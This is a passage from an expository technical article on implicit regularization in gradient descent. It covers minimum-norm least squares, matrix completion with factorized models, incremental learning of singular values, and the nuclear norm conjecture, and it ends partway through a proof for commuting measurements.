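# Implicit regularization in factorized models trained by gradient descent, and the lazy-training critique

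## The problem: many solutions fit, and training picks one

In machine learning, implicit regularization is the tendency of a training procedure to favor some of the solutions that fit the data, even though the loss has no term penalizing the others. The loss is the function that training reduces, which measures how far a model's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. Explicit regularization adds a term to the loss that penalizes, for example, large weights, whereas the bias in implicit regularization comes from the path that training takes. Much of the theory concerns factorized models, which represent the object they learn as a product of trainable pieces, such as a matrix $W = UV^\top$. When training starts from very small weights, these models tend to end at simple solutions, meaning matrices of low rank or vectors with few nonzero entries.

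The training procedure in question is nearly always gradient descent. Write $w$ for the list of a model's adjustable numbers (its weights, or parameters) and $L(w)$ for the loss. Each step moves the weights a little way downhill,

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\,\nabla L(w_k),$$

where the gradient $\nabla L$ collects the slopes of the loss in every direction and $\eta$ is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent, the everyday version, estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Proofs often replace the steps with gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small ones, which obeys the differential equation $dw/dt = -\nabla L(w)$.

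A model is overparametrized when it has more parameters than the data can determine. Many settings of $w$ then give zero loss, so the loss doesn't distinguish between them, even though their predictions on new examples can differ greatly.

### Networks that can fit noise

An experiment with random labels made this problem urgent. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on pictures whose labels they had replaced with random ones. A small version of the Inception network, with 1,649,402 weights, perfectly fitted random labels on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR10. It scored 9.78% on test pictures, about what guessing would give with ten classes. The same network, trained on the true labels without any explicit regularizer, also fitted its training set perfectly but scored 85.75% on the test.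 On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any retuning of the training settings.

The architecture, the number of weights and the optimizer were the same in both CIFAR10 runs, so none of them can explain by itself why one run generalizes and the other does not. Classical guarantees bound the gap between training and test error by the richness of the set of functions a model can express, and such a bound is vacuous when the set is rich enough to fit pure noise. Explicit regularizers don't explain the difference either, since random cropping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) together raised test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. The remaining explanation is some fit between the structure of real data and the particular zero-loss solution that gradient descent reaches.

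### The simplest case, with proof

Linear regression with fewer examples than parameters is a simple case in which many solutions fit the data and training picks one. Let $X$ be an $m \times d$ matrix whose rows are the examples, with $m < d$ and linearly independent rows, and let $y$ hold the $m$ target values. The loss is $L(w) = \tfrac12\|Xw - y\|_2^2$, where the ℓ2 norm $\|w\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$ is ordinary length. Infinitely many $w$ satisfy $Xw = y$. Gradient descent started at $w = 0$ converges to the shortest of them, which can be proved in three steps.

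1. The gradient is $X^\top(Xw - y)$, a weighted sum of the rows of $X$ in which the current errors are the weights. Every iterate therefore has the form $w_k = X^\top s_k$ for some vector $s_k$. Descent has $d$ dimensions available and never leaves the $m$-dimensional span of the data.
2. The loss is convex, so with a small enough step size descent brings it to zero. The limit $\hat w$ satisfies both $X\hat w = y$ and $\hat w = X^\top s$ for some $s$.
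3. Take any other solution $v$. Since $X(v - \hat w) = 0$, the inner product $\langle v - \hat w, \hat w\rangle = \langle X(v-\hat w), s\rangle$ is zero. By Pythagoras, $\|v\|_2^2 = \|\hat w\|_2^2 + \|v - \hat w\|_2^2$, which is larger than $\|\hat w\|_2^2$.

*Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same conclusion by matching the two properties in step 2 to the optimality conditions for minimizing the norm subject to fitting the data. This method also works for harder models.

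For example, suppose the data require $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$. Every gradient points along $(1, 2)$, so descent from zero moves along that line and stops at $(1, 2)$, which has length about 2.24. The solution $(0, 2.5)$ is longer but sparser, since it uses only one coordinate. It also has a smaller ℓ1 norm, $\|w\|_1 = \sum_i |w_i|$, of 2.5 compared with 3. Minimizing the ℓ1 norm tends to produce vectors with many zeros, while minimizing the ℓ2 norm spreads the weight across coordinates. From a nonzero start $w_0$, the iterates are $w_0 + X^\top s_k$, and descent ends at the solution nearest to $w_0$. If it starts at $(5, 0)$, which already fits, it does not move.

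The loss has no term for the length of the weight vector. Gerbelot and colleagues point out that coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, reaches approximately the minimum-ℓ1 solution of the same problem, so the preference for a short solution comes from the algorithm.

How well the preferred solution predicts depends on how the data are represented. Zhang and colleagues computed the minimum-norm fit on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and got a test error of 1.2% without explicit regularization. When they first passed the images through a wavelet transform, the error fell to 0.6%, but the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. The norm can rank solutions within one representation of the data, but it is a poor guide for comparing solutions across representations. A good explanation of generalization therefore has to account for where the representation comes from.

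### Matrices with missing entries

*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) argued, before the random-label experiments, that some hidden factor other than network size controls the capacity of neural networks. It also drew the analogy with matrices that the field has used ever since.

Any $n \times n$ matrix $M$ has a singular value decomposition $M = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$, where the $u_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors, as are the $v_k$, and the singular values $\sigma_k \geq 0$ give the strength of each piece. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The Frobenius norm $\|M\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the ℓ2 norm of the singular values. The nuclear norm $\|M\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values, which is their ℓ1 norm. *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear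 Norm Minimization* (Recht, Fazel and Parrilo, 2007) explains that minimizing the nuclear norm of a matrix in place of its rank is analogous to minimizing the ℓ1 norm of a vector in place of its number of nonzero entries. Among matrices with no singular value above one, the nuclear norm is the best convex approximation of the rank.

Matrix sensing is the task of recovering an unknown matrix $W^*$ from $m$ linear measurements $y_i = \langle A_i, W^*\rangle$, where $\langle A, W\rangle$ is the sum of the entrywise products of the two matrices. In matrix completion, each measurement reveals a single entry. The standard example is film recommendation, where the rows are viewers, the columns are films, and most ratings are missing. Razin and Cohen (2020) explain in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* that matrix completion interests deep learning theorists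 because the revealed entries act as a training set and the hidden ones as a test set, so generalization means predicting the hidden entries accurately.

Without an assumption about $W^*$, the hidden entries can't be recovered, because each could be any number. Assuming that $W^*$ has low rank can make recovery possible. Candès and Tao (2009), in *The Power of Convex Relaxation*, count the degrees of freedom of an $n \times n$ matrix of rank $r$ as $2nr - r^2$. For $n = 100$ and $r = 2$ this is 396, consisting of two singular values, 197 numbers for the left singular vectors and 197 for the right. The matrix has 10,000 entries. If fewer than 396 are observed, infinitely many matrices of rank at most 2 can agree with them, whichever entries they are. Randomly placed observations must number on the order of $nr\log n$, since every row and column must appear in the sample. Even with enough observations,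 directly finding the lowest-rank fit is NP-hard in general, and Candès and Tao knew of no algorithm that did it in practical time once $n$ reached about 10.

If gradient descent runs directly on the entries of $W$, starting from $W = 0$ with squared error on the measurements as the loss, the gradient is $\sum_i r_i A_i$, where $r_i$ is the current error on measurement $i$. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the ℓ2 norm of its entries, so the proof for least squares applies unchanged: descent stays in the span of the $A_i$ and reaches the fit with minimum Frobenius norm. In matrix completion, each $A_i$ is zero except at one observed cell, so the hidden entries always have zero gradient and stay at zero.

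This solution fits the observed entries perfectly but is useless for predicting the missing ones. Take the $2 \times 2$ matrix of all ones and hide the top-left entry. Descent on $W$ fills the gap with 0, giving a matrix with rank 2, Frobenius norm 1.73 and nuclear norm 2.24. Filling it with 1 instead gives rank 1, a larger Frobenius norm (2) and a smaller nuclear norm (also 2). *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) reports the same failure on MovieLens, a set of about 100,000 ratings by 943 users of 1,682 films. Descent on $W$ fitted the training ratings but had a test error of 1.000, the same as predicting zero for every held-out rating. Descent on a factorized version, started near zero, had a test error of 0.2631.

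### Why a factorized model is a linear network

The factorized version replaces $W$ with $UV^\top$ and runs gradient descent on the entries of $U$ and $V$. This model is a neural network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear activation between them. It multiplies an input vector $x$ by $V^\top$ and then by $U$, and it has $k$ hidden units, where $k$ is the number of columns in each of $U$ and $V$. Longer products $W_N \cdots W_1$ are linear networks with $N$ layers. When $W^*$ is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, theorists often use the single-factor form $UU^\top$.

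The rank of $UV^\top$ is at most $k$, so a small $k$ would force the rank down. The interesting case is when $k$ doesn't limit the rank. For $100 \times 100$ matrices, $k = 100$ imposes no limit, because setting $U = W$ and $V$ to the identity gives any matrix $W$. The factorized model can then express the same matrices as before and reach the same zero-loss fits, including the one with zeros in every gap. It has 20,000 parameters where $W$ had 10,000, and many settings of them give the same matrix, because $UG$ and $V(G^{-1})^\top$ have the same product as $U$ and $V$ for every invertible $G$. On MovieLens, Gunasekar and colleagues used $k = 943$, the smaller dimension of the table, so a cap on the rank cannot explain the improvement from 1.000 to 0.2631.

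Factorizing changes the path that gradient descent takes. The slope of the loss with respect to $U$ is the old gradient multiplied by $V$, and the slope with respect to $V$ is its transpose multiplied by $U$, so each factor's movement depends on the current size of the other. The span argument no longer holds, because the gradient is no longer a fixed set of directions weighted by errors. At $U = V = 0$ both slopes are zero and training never begins, which is why the results in this field are stated for a start *near* zero.

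### Is it really gradient descent that picks?

The volume hypothesis is that the architecture alone explains generalization, because most weight settings that fit the data also generalize. The natural test is to fit the data without gradient descent. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) analysed guess and check, a procedure that draws random weights until a draw fits the measurements.

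Guess and check fails for wide factorizations. As the width $k$ grows, the probability that a draw fitting the measurements is also right in the unmeasured directions converges to the probability for a draw made without looking at the data. With Gaussian weights, the gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$. This happens because the product of very wide random factors looks like a matrix of independent Gaussian entries, in which the measured part is independent of the rest. In experiments on $5 \times 5$ matrices of rank one, with 15 measurements and two layers, gradient descent from a small initialization recovered the matrix well at every width, for both linear and tanh networks.

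The result reverses for deep linear networks. Alexander and colleagues also proved that, with the product rescaled to unit norm, guess and check approaches perfect recovery as the number of layers grows. Their theorem covers only true matrices of rank one, though, and the proof works because a long product of random Gaussian matrices is itself close to rank one, so the guesses already resemble the answer. In the two-layer model with full-size factors, on which most of the theory rests, the choice among solutions does depend on gradient descent.

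### Small starts and lazy training

The central claim about factorized models is that training a product of factors from near zero favours simple solutions. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured more precisely that training converges to the fit with minimum nuclear norm, though later work challenged this.

Lazy training is a different mechanism, in which the weights move so little that the model behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights, although the loss still falls to zero. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) contrasts linear networks, which are linear in their input and nonlinear in their weights, with lazily trained networks, which are linear in their weights and can remain nonlinear in their input. Because lazy models are linear in their weights, the least-squares proof above applies to them, with the model's gradients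 at the starting weights in place of the rows of $X$. Gradient descent therefore ends at the solution closest to the starting weights. This is also implicit regularization, but it requires neither a product of factors nor a small initialization.

The objection is that a lazy model's features, the internal quantities it computes from its input and bases its answer on, stay as they were at random initialization. Simon and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how to define feature learning but agree that, at minimum, the hidden activations for a given input must change during training. These activations do not change in the infinitely wide lazy limit, and linearized models often overestimate how many examples a real network needs.

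## How factorizing a matrix changes the path of gradient descent

The path of a factorized model is easiest to work out in the symmetric case, $W = UU^\top$, where $U$ is the same size as $W$. Suppose training reduces $\tfrac12 f(UU^\top)$, where $f(W)$ is the loss as a function of the product and the factor of $\tfrac12$ simplifies the formulas. Let $\nabla f(W)$ be the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$ with respect to the entries of $W$. Because $W$ is symmetric, we can assume without loss of generality that $f(W) = f(W^\top)$, which makes $\nabla f(W)$ symmetric too.

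### From the factor to the product

By the chain rule, gradient flow on the factor is $dU/dt = -\nabla f(W)\,U$. Both copies of $U$ in the product change, so the product rule gives

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = \frac{dU}{dt}U^\top + U\frac{dU^\top}{dt} = -\nabla f(W)\,W - W\,\nabla f(W).$$

The factor no longer appears, so the motion of the product depends only on the product itself. Gradient flow directly on the entries of $W$ follows $dW/dt = -\nabla f(W)$. Factorizing therefore multiplies the gradient by the current value of $W$, once on each side. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, base their analysis on the equation for the factorized flow.

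Let $v$ be a unit eigenvector of $W$ with eigenvalue $\sigma$, and let $g = -v^\top \nabla f(W)\, v$ be the rate at which the loss falls as $\sigma$ grows. Under gradient descent on $W$ itself, $\sigma$ grows at rate $g$. Under gradient descent on the factors, it grows at rate $2\sigma g$, in proportion to its current size. For the same $g$, a direction with $\sigma = 1$ grows a thousand times faster than one with $\sigma = 0.001$, and a direction with $\sigma = 0$ does not grow at all.

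The gradient also has mixed components, which turn the eigenvectors. The equation multiplies the component along $v_i v_j^\top$ by $\sigma_i + \sigma_j$. This is how training reaches entries that no measurement touches. In the earlier example of a $2\times 2$ matrix of ones, the hidden top-left entry now obeys

$$\frac{dW_{11}}{dt} = 2\,(1 - W_{12})\,W_{12},$$

so it begins to move as soon as its neighbour $W_{12}$ is no longer zero.

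### Leaving zero

At $W = 0$ the velocity is zero, although zero usually fits the data badly. Let $Q = -\nabla f(0)$, with eigenvalues $\mu_1 \geq \mu_2 \geq \dots$ and unit eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$. For small $U$ the training loss is approximately

$$\tfrac12 f(0) - \tfrac12\sum_i \mu_i\,\|U^\top v_i\|_2^2 .$$

The loss has no first-order term at the origin, so its surface is flat there. If $\mu_1 > 0$, the surface curves downwards along $v_1$, which makes the origin a strict saddle. The term applies even when the surface curves downwards in every direction. Li and colleagues prove that when $f$ is convex, every stationary point of this factorized loss is either a global minimum or a strict saddle. They also prove that gradient flow from a random start has probability zero of converging to a strict saddle, so the origin delays training but does not trap it.

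While $W$ is small, $\nabla f(W)$ stays close to $-Q$ and the flow is approximately linear, $dU/dt = QU$, with solution

$$U(t) = \sum_i e^{\mu_i t}\, v_i v_i^\top U(0).$$

This is a continuous version of power iteration, which finds a matrix's leading eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. The part of $W$ along $v_i$ grows as $e^{2\mu_i t}$. If the two largest eigenvalues of $Q$ are 4 and 1, the ratio of the first part to the second grows as $e^{6t}$, or about 400-fold per unit of time. Almost any small initialization becomes nearly rank one if it has some component along $v_1$ and $W$ stays small for long enough. A smaller initialization makes this phase longer, so $W$ ends it closer to rank one.

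In matrix completion with squared error, $Q$ is just the table of observed entries with zeros in the gaps. For the $2\times2$ example it has eigenvalues 1.62 and −0.62, and its leading eigenvector is proportional to $(1, 1.62)$. The early $W$ is therefore close to a multiple of

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1.62\\ 1.62 & 2.62\end{pmatrix},$$

in which the hidden entry is already positive. A rank-one matrix $uu^\top$ fits the three visible ones only if $u = \pm(1,1)$, which puts a 1 in the gap. As the starting scale shrinks to zero, the endpoint of the flow approaches this solution.

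### Two eigenvalues, one after the other

The linear picture fails once $W$ is no longer small. If the data reveal every entry of a target $W^*$, an exact formula covers the whole run. Take $f(W) = \tfrac12\|W - W^*\|_F^2$, where $W^*$ has positive eigenvalues $\mu_i$, and start from $W(0) = \varepsilon I$, a small multiple of the identity matrix. The factor then starts at scale $\alpha = \sqrt{\varepsilon}$. In the eigenvector basis of $W^*$ the matrix $W$ stays diagonal, and each diagonal entry follows its own equation,

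$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt} = 2\sigma_i(\mu_i - \sigma_i), \qquad \sigma_i(t) = \frac{\varepsilon\mu_i}{\varepsilon + (\mu_i - \varepsilon)\,e^{-2\mu_i t}} .$$

This is a logistic curve. It starts at a small value, grows exponentially but slowly at first, then rises quickly and levels off at $\mu_i$. It reaches half that value at $t = \frac{1}{2\mu_i}\log\frac{\mu_i - \varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$.

Let the target eigenvalues be 4 and 1, and let $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$. The learned values reach half their targets at about $t = 1.9$ and $t = 6.9$. At $t = 4$ they are about 4.00 and 0.003, so the product is nearly the best rank-one approximation of the target. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the half-way times are about 0.46 and 1.10, and the two rises overlap. When the larger value reaches 90% of its target, the smaller is already at 0.32, compared with 0.00008 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$. In gradient descent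 on $W$ itself, started from zero, both values reach half their targets at $t = \log 2 \approx 0.69$ and keep the ratio 4 to 1 throughout, so neither is learned before the other.

The separation comes from the logarithm in the half-way time. For small $\varepsilon$ the gap between the two times is roughly $\left(\frac12 - \frac18\right)\log\frac1\varepsilon$, so every tenfold cut in $\varepsilon$ widens it by about 0.86. Training time also grows only logarithmically in $1/\varepsilon$. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (Min and Vidal, 2025) uses this separation to derive explicit stopping windows. For the example with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, its bounds put $W$ within 0.1 of the best rank-one matrix in spectral norm (the largest singular value of the difference) from $t \approx 2.4$ to $t \approx 5.8$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, they give no window.

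The exact solutions are older than the recent interest in implicit regularization. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived them for linear networks with one hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. For each input-output mode, meaning one singular direction of the correlation between inputs and targets, they let $a$ and $b$ be its strengths in the two layers and $s$ its strength in the data, and found

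$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab).$$

When $a = b$, the product $u = ab$ obeys $du/dt = 2u(s-u)$, the same logistic equation, and the time needed to learn a mode is inversely proportional to its strength. Their derivation assumes that the initial weights line up with the singular vectors of the data. But the formula closely matched the linear network's learning curves in simulations with 32 input patterns and small random initial weights. It also did reasonably well for a tanh network, although they warned that this probably depends on the problem.

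The pattern also appears with finite step sizes. In *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization*, Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues (2021) ran ordinary gradient descent on a $200\times200$ target with eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1. They tracked the effective rank, defined as the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value. It fell from 200 at the identity initialization to 1, then rose to the target's 1.6, with plateaus at the effective ranks of the target's best rank-one, rank-two and rank-three approximations. *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) extends the analysis to perturbed targets and proves that the low-rank intervals are stable.

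When every entry is observed, only one matrix fits the data, so the flow ends at $W^*$ whatever its rank. The order in which directions are learned affects the final matrix when a few directions are enough to fit the data. Suppose the only measurement of a $2\times 2$ matrix is $4W_{11} + W_{22} = 4$. The same error drives both diagonal entries, weighted by 4 for $W_{11}$ and by 1 for $W_{22}$, so the factorized flow from $W(0) = \varepsilon I$ keeps $W_{22}/\varepsilon = (W_{11}/\varepsilon)^{1/4}$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, it stops near $W_{11} = 1$ and $W_{22} = 0.00003$, which is almost exactly rank one. Gradient descent directly on $W$ from zero stops at $W_{11} = 0.94$ and $W_{22} = 0.24$, the fit with the smallest Frobenius norm.

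### Balanced factors

A general factorization has different factors, $W = W_N \cdots W_1$, whose sizes need not match. The product then no longer determines its own motion, because the same $W$ can come from large and small factors in many combinations. A conservation law removes the difficulty for the usual starts. Each factor obeys

$$\frac{dW_j}{dt} = -(W_N\cdots W_{j+1})^\top\,\nabla f(W)\,(W_{j-1}\cdots W_1)^\top .$$

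Multiplying the equation for $W_{j+1}$ on the left by $W_{j+1}^\top$ gives the same matrix as multiplying the equation for $W_j$ on the right by $W_j^\top$. Adding the transpose to each side then shows that

$$W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1} - W_j W_j^\top$$

never changes under gradient flow. This argument comes from Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*. For the scalar modes of Saxe and colleagues the conserved quantity is $a^2 - b^2$.

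An initialization is balanced when all these differences are zero. Adjacent factors then have the same singular values, and their singular vectors match on the sides where they meet. Each singular value $\sigma$ of the product $W$ is therefore the $N$-th power of a value $\sigma^{1/N}$ that every factor shares. Factors that all equal the same multiple of the identity are exactly balanced. Small random factors are approximately balanced, because the differences are of order $\alpha^2$ when the weights are of order $\alpha$.

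The scalar case shows how much depends on balance. In general $u = ab$ moves at speed $(a^2 + b^2)(s - u)$, and

$$a^2 + b^2 = \sqrt{(a^2-b^2)^2 + 4u^2}.$$

If $a = b$, the product grows at speed $2u(s-u)$, which is slow when $u$ is small. If instead $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the product is also zero but immediately grows at speed $s$, so weak modes do not stay near zero while strong ones are learned. One-at-a-time learning therefore requires the factors themselves to start small, not just their product. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) describes the same contrast for matrices, where gradient flow that starts away from the origin learns all singular values simultaneously.

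*Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (2025) derives a closed equation for the product of the factors from some unbalanced starts, with the balanced equation as a special case. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that weight decay, a common penalty, shrinks the imbalance between the factors as $e^{-2ct}$, where $c$ is the strength of the decay.

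Exact balance also has a drawback when every factor starts at the same positive multiple of the identity. Chou and colleagues prove that gradient descent then recovers only the positive eigenvalues of a symmetric target and sends the negative ones to zero. In the directions with negative eigenvalues, all $N$ factors shrink together and stop at zero because each factor's gradient is proportional to the product of the others. Starting one factor slightly smaller than the rest fixes this. That factor crosses zero first, so the product can become negative.

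### What more factors change

Balance makes the effect of depth easy to derive. Let every factor carry $\sigma^{1/N}$ along one pair of singular vectors $u, v$ of the product, and let $g = -u^\top\nabla f(W)\,v$ be the pull on that pair. The slope for one factor is $g$ times the other $N-1$ factors, so each factor grows at rate $\sigma^{(N-1)/N} g$. Raising it to the $N$-th power multiplies the rate by $N\sigma^{(N-1)/N}$, and hence

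$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = N\,\sigma^{\,2 - 2/N}\, g .$$

Saxe and colleagues already had this equation in 2013 for squared error and aligned starts. Arora, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, proved it for any analytic loss and any balanced start, including runs in which the singular vectors turn during training. Their proof differentiates the singular value decomposition, which gives $d\sigma/dt = u^\top (dW/dt)\,v$, and inserts the equation that the 2018 paper had found for the whole product,

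$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} (WW^\top)^{\frac{j-1}{N}}\;\nabla f(W)\;(W^\top W)^{\frac{N-j}{N}} .$$

Each of the $N$ terms contributes the same power, $\sigma^{2-2/N}$. The singular vectors of $W$ can be stationary only when they align with those of the gradient. Neither equation contains the widths of the hidden layers.

The exponent is 0 for a single matrix, 1 for two factors, 4/3 for three, and approaches 2 as the number of factors grows. The table applies these rates to the example with target eigenvalues 4 and 1. It shows the smaller eigenvalue's learned value when the larger reaches 3.6, or 90% of its target.

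| Factors | Growth rate of σ | Smaller value, start $W(0) = 10^{-6}I$ | Smaller value, start $W(0) = 0.1\,I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $g$ | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 2 | $2\sigma g$ | 0.00008 | 0.32 |
| 3 | $3\sigma^{4/3} g$ | 0.0000024 | 0.20 |

Going from two factors to three changes how values grow near zero. With two factors, the smaller value grows exponentially while the larger one is being learned, and in the example it multiplies by 77. In general it reaches a size of order $\varepsilon^{1-\mu_2/\mu_1}$ in that time, which is far larger than $\varepsilon$ when the two eigenvalues are close. With three or more factors, growth from a small value is so slow at first that the smaller value multiplies only by a constant, about 2.4 in the example, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Li and colleagues proved a version of this for losses that a rank-one matrix can minimize. With at least three factors,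 an identity initialization, and some regularity conditions, the flow passes within order $\varepsilon$ of that rank-one solution. They also found that factors beyond the third add little to this effect. In matrix completion experiments, deeper factorizations recovered low-rank matrices from fewer entries.

Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, asked how small the starting value $\varepsilon$ must be for singular values to be learned one after the other. They count two values as learned this way if, for instance, the first reaches 90% of its target before the second exceeds 10% of its own. With two factors, the largest $\varepsilon$ that achieves this shrinks exponentially as the two targets approach each other, while with three or more it shrinks only polynomially. For targets 1.1 and 1, their bounds guarantee separation with three factors for any $\varepsilon$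 up to about $10^{-7}$, or starting weights of about 0.005. With two factors, the logistic formula puts the limit near $\varepsilon = 3.5\times10^{-21}$, or weights of about $6\times 10^{-11}$, which nobody uses in practice. The two-factor model is the easiest to analyse, but at ordinary starting weights it shows clean separation only when the singular values lie far apart.

Depth makes the escape from zero much slower. With $N \geq 3$ factors a value starting at $\varepsilon$ takes a time of about

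$$\frac{1}{(N-2)\,\mu\,\varepsilon^{1-2/N}}$$

to leave the neighbourhood of zero, a power of $1/\varepsilon$ where two factors need only a logarithm. In the example with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the half-way times rise from 1.9 and 6.9 to about 25 and 99. The shape of the loss explains the delay. A product of three small numbers has no second-order term, so the surface at the origin has no downward curvature for descent to follow. Wendin and Altafini call such points non-strict saddles and note that the plateaus around them can cause a training run to stop too early. Arora and colleagues saw this in their 2018 experiments on a regression task with 128 features. From a near-zero start a network with four layers made no visible progress for about 65,000 iterations, and one with eight layers was still stuck after 100,000. Both began learning immediately when the factors started near the identity,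 but such a start gives up the small product on which one-at-a-time learning depends.

The 2018 paper also proved that the modified gradient is not the gradient of any function of $W$ when a linear network has a single output and more than two layers, and the gradient of the loss is continuous near zero and nonzero at zero. Gradient descent on $W$ therefore cannot follow the same path, whatever penalty is added to the loss. The proof integrates the modified gradient around a closed loop near the origin and gets a nonzero result, whereas the integral of a function's gradient around a closed loop is always zero.

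## The nuclear norm conjecture and its counterexamples

A factorized model that starts near zero grows its strongest directions first, so it tends to end close to a low-rank matrix. In 2017 Gunasekar and colleagues proposed, more precisely, that it ends at the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. If this were true, the nuclear norm would identify which solution gradient descent reaches in factorized models, as the ℓ2 norm does in least squares. That solution would also be easy to compute, because minimizing the nuclear norm is a convex problem. The conjecture holds only in some cases.

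### The conjecture

Let $A_1, \dots, A_m$ be symmetric and linearly independent measurement matrices with results $y_1, \dots, y_m$, and let $W = UU^\top$ with a square factor $U$. Such a $W$ is positive semidefinite, meaning symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, so its nuclear norm equals its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. Fix any full-rank positive semidefinite matrix $W_{\text{init}}$, start gradient flow at $W(0) = \varepsilon W_{\text{init}}$, and let $W_\infty(\varepsilon)$ be the matrix at which the flow ends. The conjecture is that if the limit $\hat W = \lim_{\varepsilon\to 0} W_\infty(\varepsilon)$ exists and fits every measurement exactly, then

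$$\hat W \in \arg\min_{W \succeq 0}\ \|W\|_* \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle A_i, W\rangle = y_i \ \text{ for all } i .$$

The initialization must have full rank because gradient flow never changes the rank of $W$ in finite time. If $W$ started at rank 2, its rank would stay at 2 or below for reasons unrelated to the nuclear norm. The conjecture first takes time to infinity, then shrinks the starting scale $\varepsilon$ to zero. It makes no exact prediction for a particular $\varepsilon$ or for steps of finite size. It also does not assume that the data come from a low-rank matrix.

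Rectangular problems with $W = UV^\top$ reduce to this setting. Stacking $U$ on top of $V$ gives a single factor whose product with its transpose is a larger positive semidefinite matrix, with $W$ as its top-right block. The smallest possible trace of such a matrix is twice the nuclear norm of $W$, so the conjecture carries over.

### The experiments

Gunasekar and colleagues first tested planted problems, in which they generated measurements from a chosen $50\times50$ positive semidefinite matrix. Gradient descent on a full-size $U$ from a small start recovered a rank-2 target well from 300 random measurements, although a symmetric $50\times50$ matrix has 1,275 free entries. It also recovered a target whose eigenvalues decayed gradually. With only 25 measurements, no method could recover the target, but the solutions still had low nuclear norms. In these tests, the runs that started from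 $\|U(0)\|_F = 10^{-4}$ with a step size of $10^{-3}$ reached nuclear norms almost equal to the minimum.

They then searched a grid of small problems exhaustively. A symmetric $3\times3$ matrix has six distinct entries, and there are 15 ways to reveal four of them. For each way, they tried every combination of ten evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, which gives 150,000 problems in total. They discarded the problems that no positive semidefinite matrix fits. On the rest, most runs that started at norm $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-3}$ ended with nearly minimal nuclear norm, and they thought numerical error could explain the largest deviation. Runs that started at norm 1 agreed less closely with the minimum.

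The MovieLens film ratings gave a less tidy picture.

| | Fit with minimum nuclear norm | Descent on the factors | Descent on $W$ itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0.288 | 0.263 | 1.000 |
| Nuclear norm | 8,391 | 8,876 | 20,912 |

Descent on the factors came much closer to the minimum nuclear norm than descent on $W$. But it ended about 6% above the minimum, and it predicted better than the minimum-norm fit. The run used a fairly coarse step size of $10^{-2}$, so this gap alone doesn't contradict a claim about infinitesimal step sizes and initializations. Some of the simulated matrix problems also showed a visible gap, even at $\|U(0)\|_F = 10^{-4}$. Gunasekar and colleagues listed three possible causes: an initialization that was still too large, numerical error, or a conjecture that was too strong. They thought their evidence supported at least an approximate version of the conjecture.

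### The proof for commuting measurements

Two matrices commute when $A_iA_j = A_jA_i$. If all the measurement matrices commute, the flow has an explicit solution. Let $r_i(t) = \langle A_i, W(t)\rangle - y_i$ be the current errors, let $s_i(t) = -\int_0^t r_i$ be their accumulated negatives, and let $S(t) = \sum_i s_i(t) A_i$. Then

$$W(t) = e^{S(t)}\, W(0)\, e^{S(t)},$$

where the exponential of a symmetric matrix keeps its eigenvectors and replaces each eigenvalue $\lambda$ with $e^\lambda$. Differentiating this expression gives back the equation $dW/dt = -\nabla f(W)W - W\nabla f(W)$ from the previous section. The step uses the rule that the derivative of $e^{S}$ is $\frac{dS}{dt}e^{S}$, which needs $S$ and its derivative to commute.

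The path therefore has only $m$ degrees of freedom, the numbers $s_1, \dots, s_m$. The iterates stay on a curved surface, whereas in the least-squares proof they stay in the span of the data. It remains to show that the zero-loss point they reach minimizes the nuclear norm.

A matrix $W$ that fits the data has minimum nuclear norm if some combination $M = \sum_i \nu_i A_i$ has no eigenvalue above 1 and satisfies $MW = W$, meaning that $M$ has eigenvalue 1 in every direction that $W$ occupies. To see why, take any other positive semidefinite fit $Z$. Then

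$$\operatorname{tr} Z \;\geq\; \langle M, Z\rangle = \sum_i \nu_i y_i = \langle M, W\rangle = \operatorname{tr} W .$$

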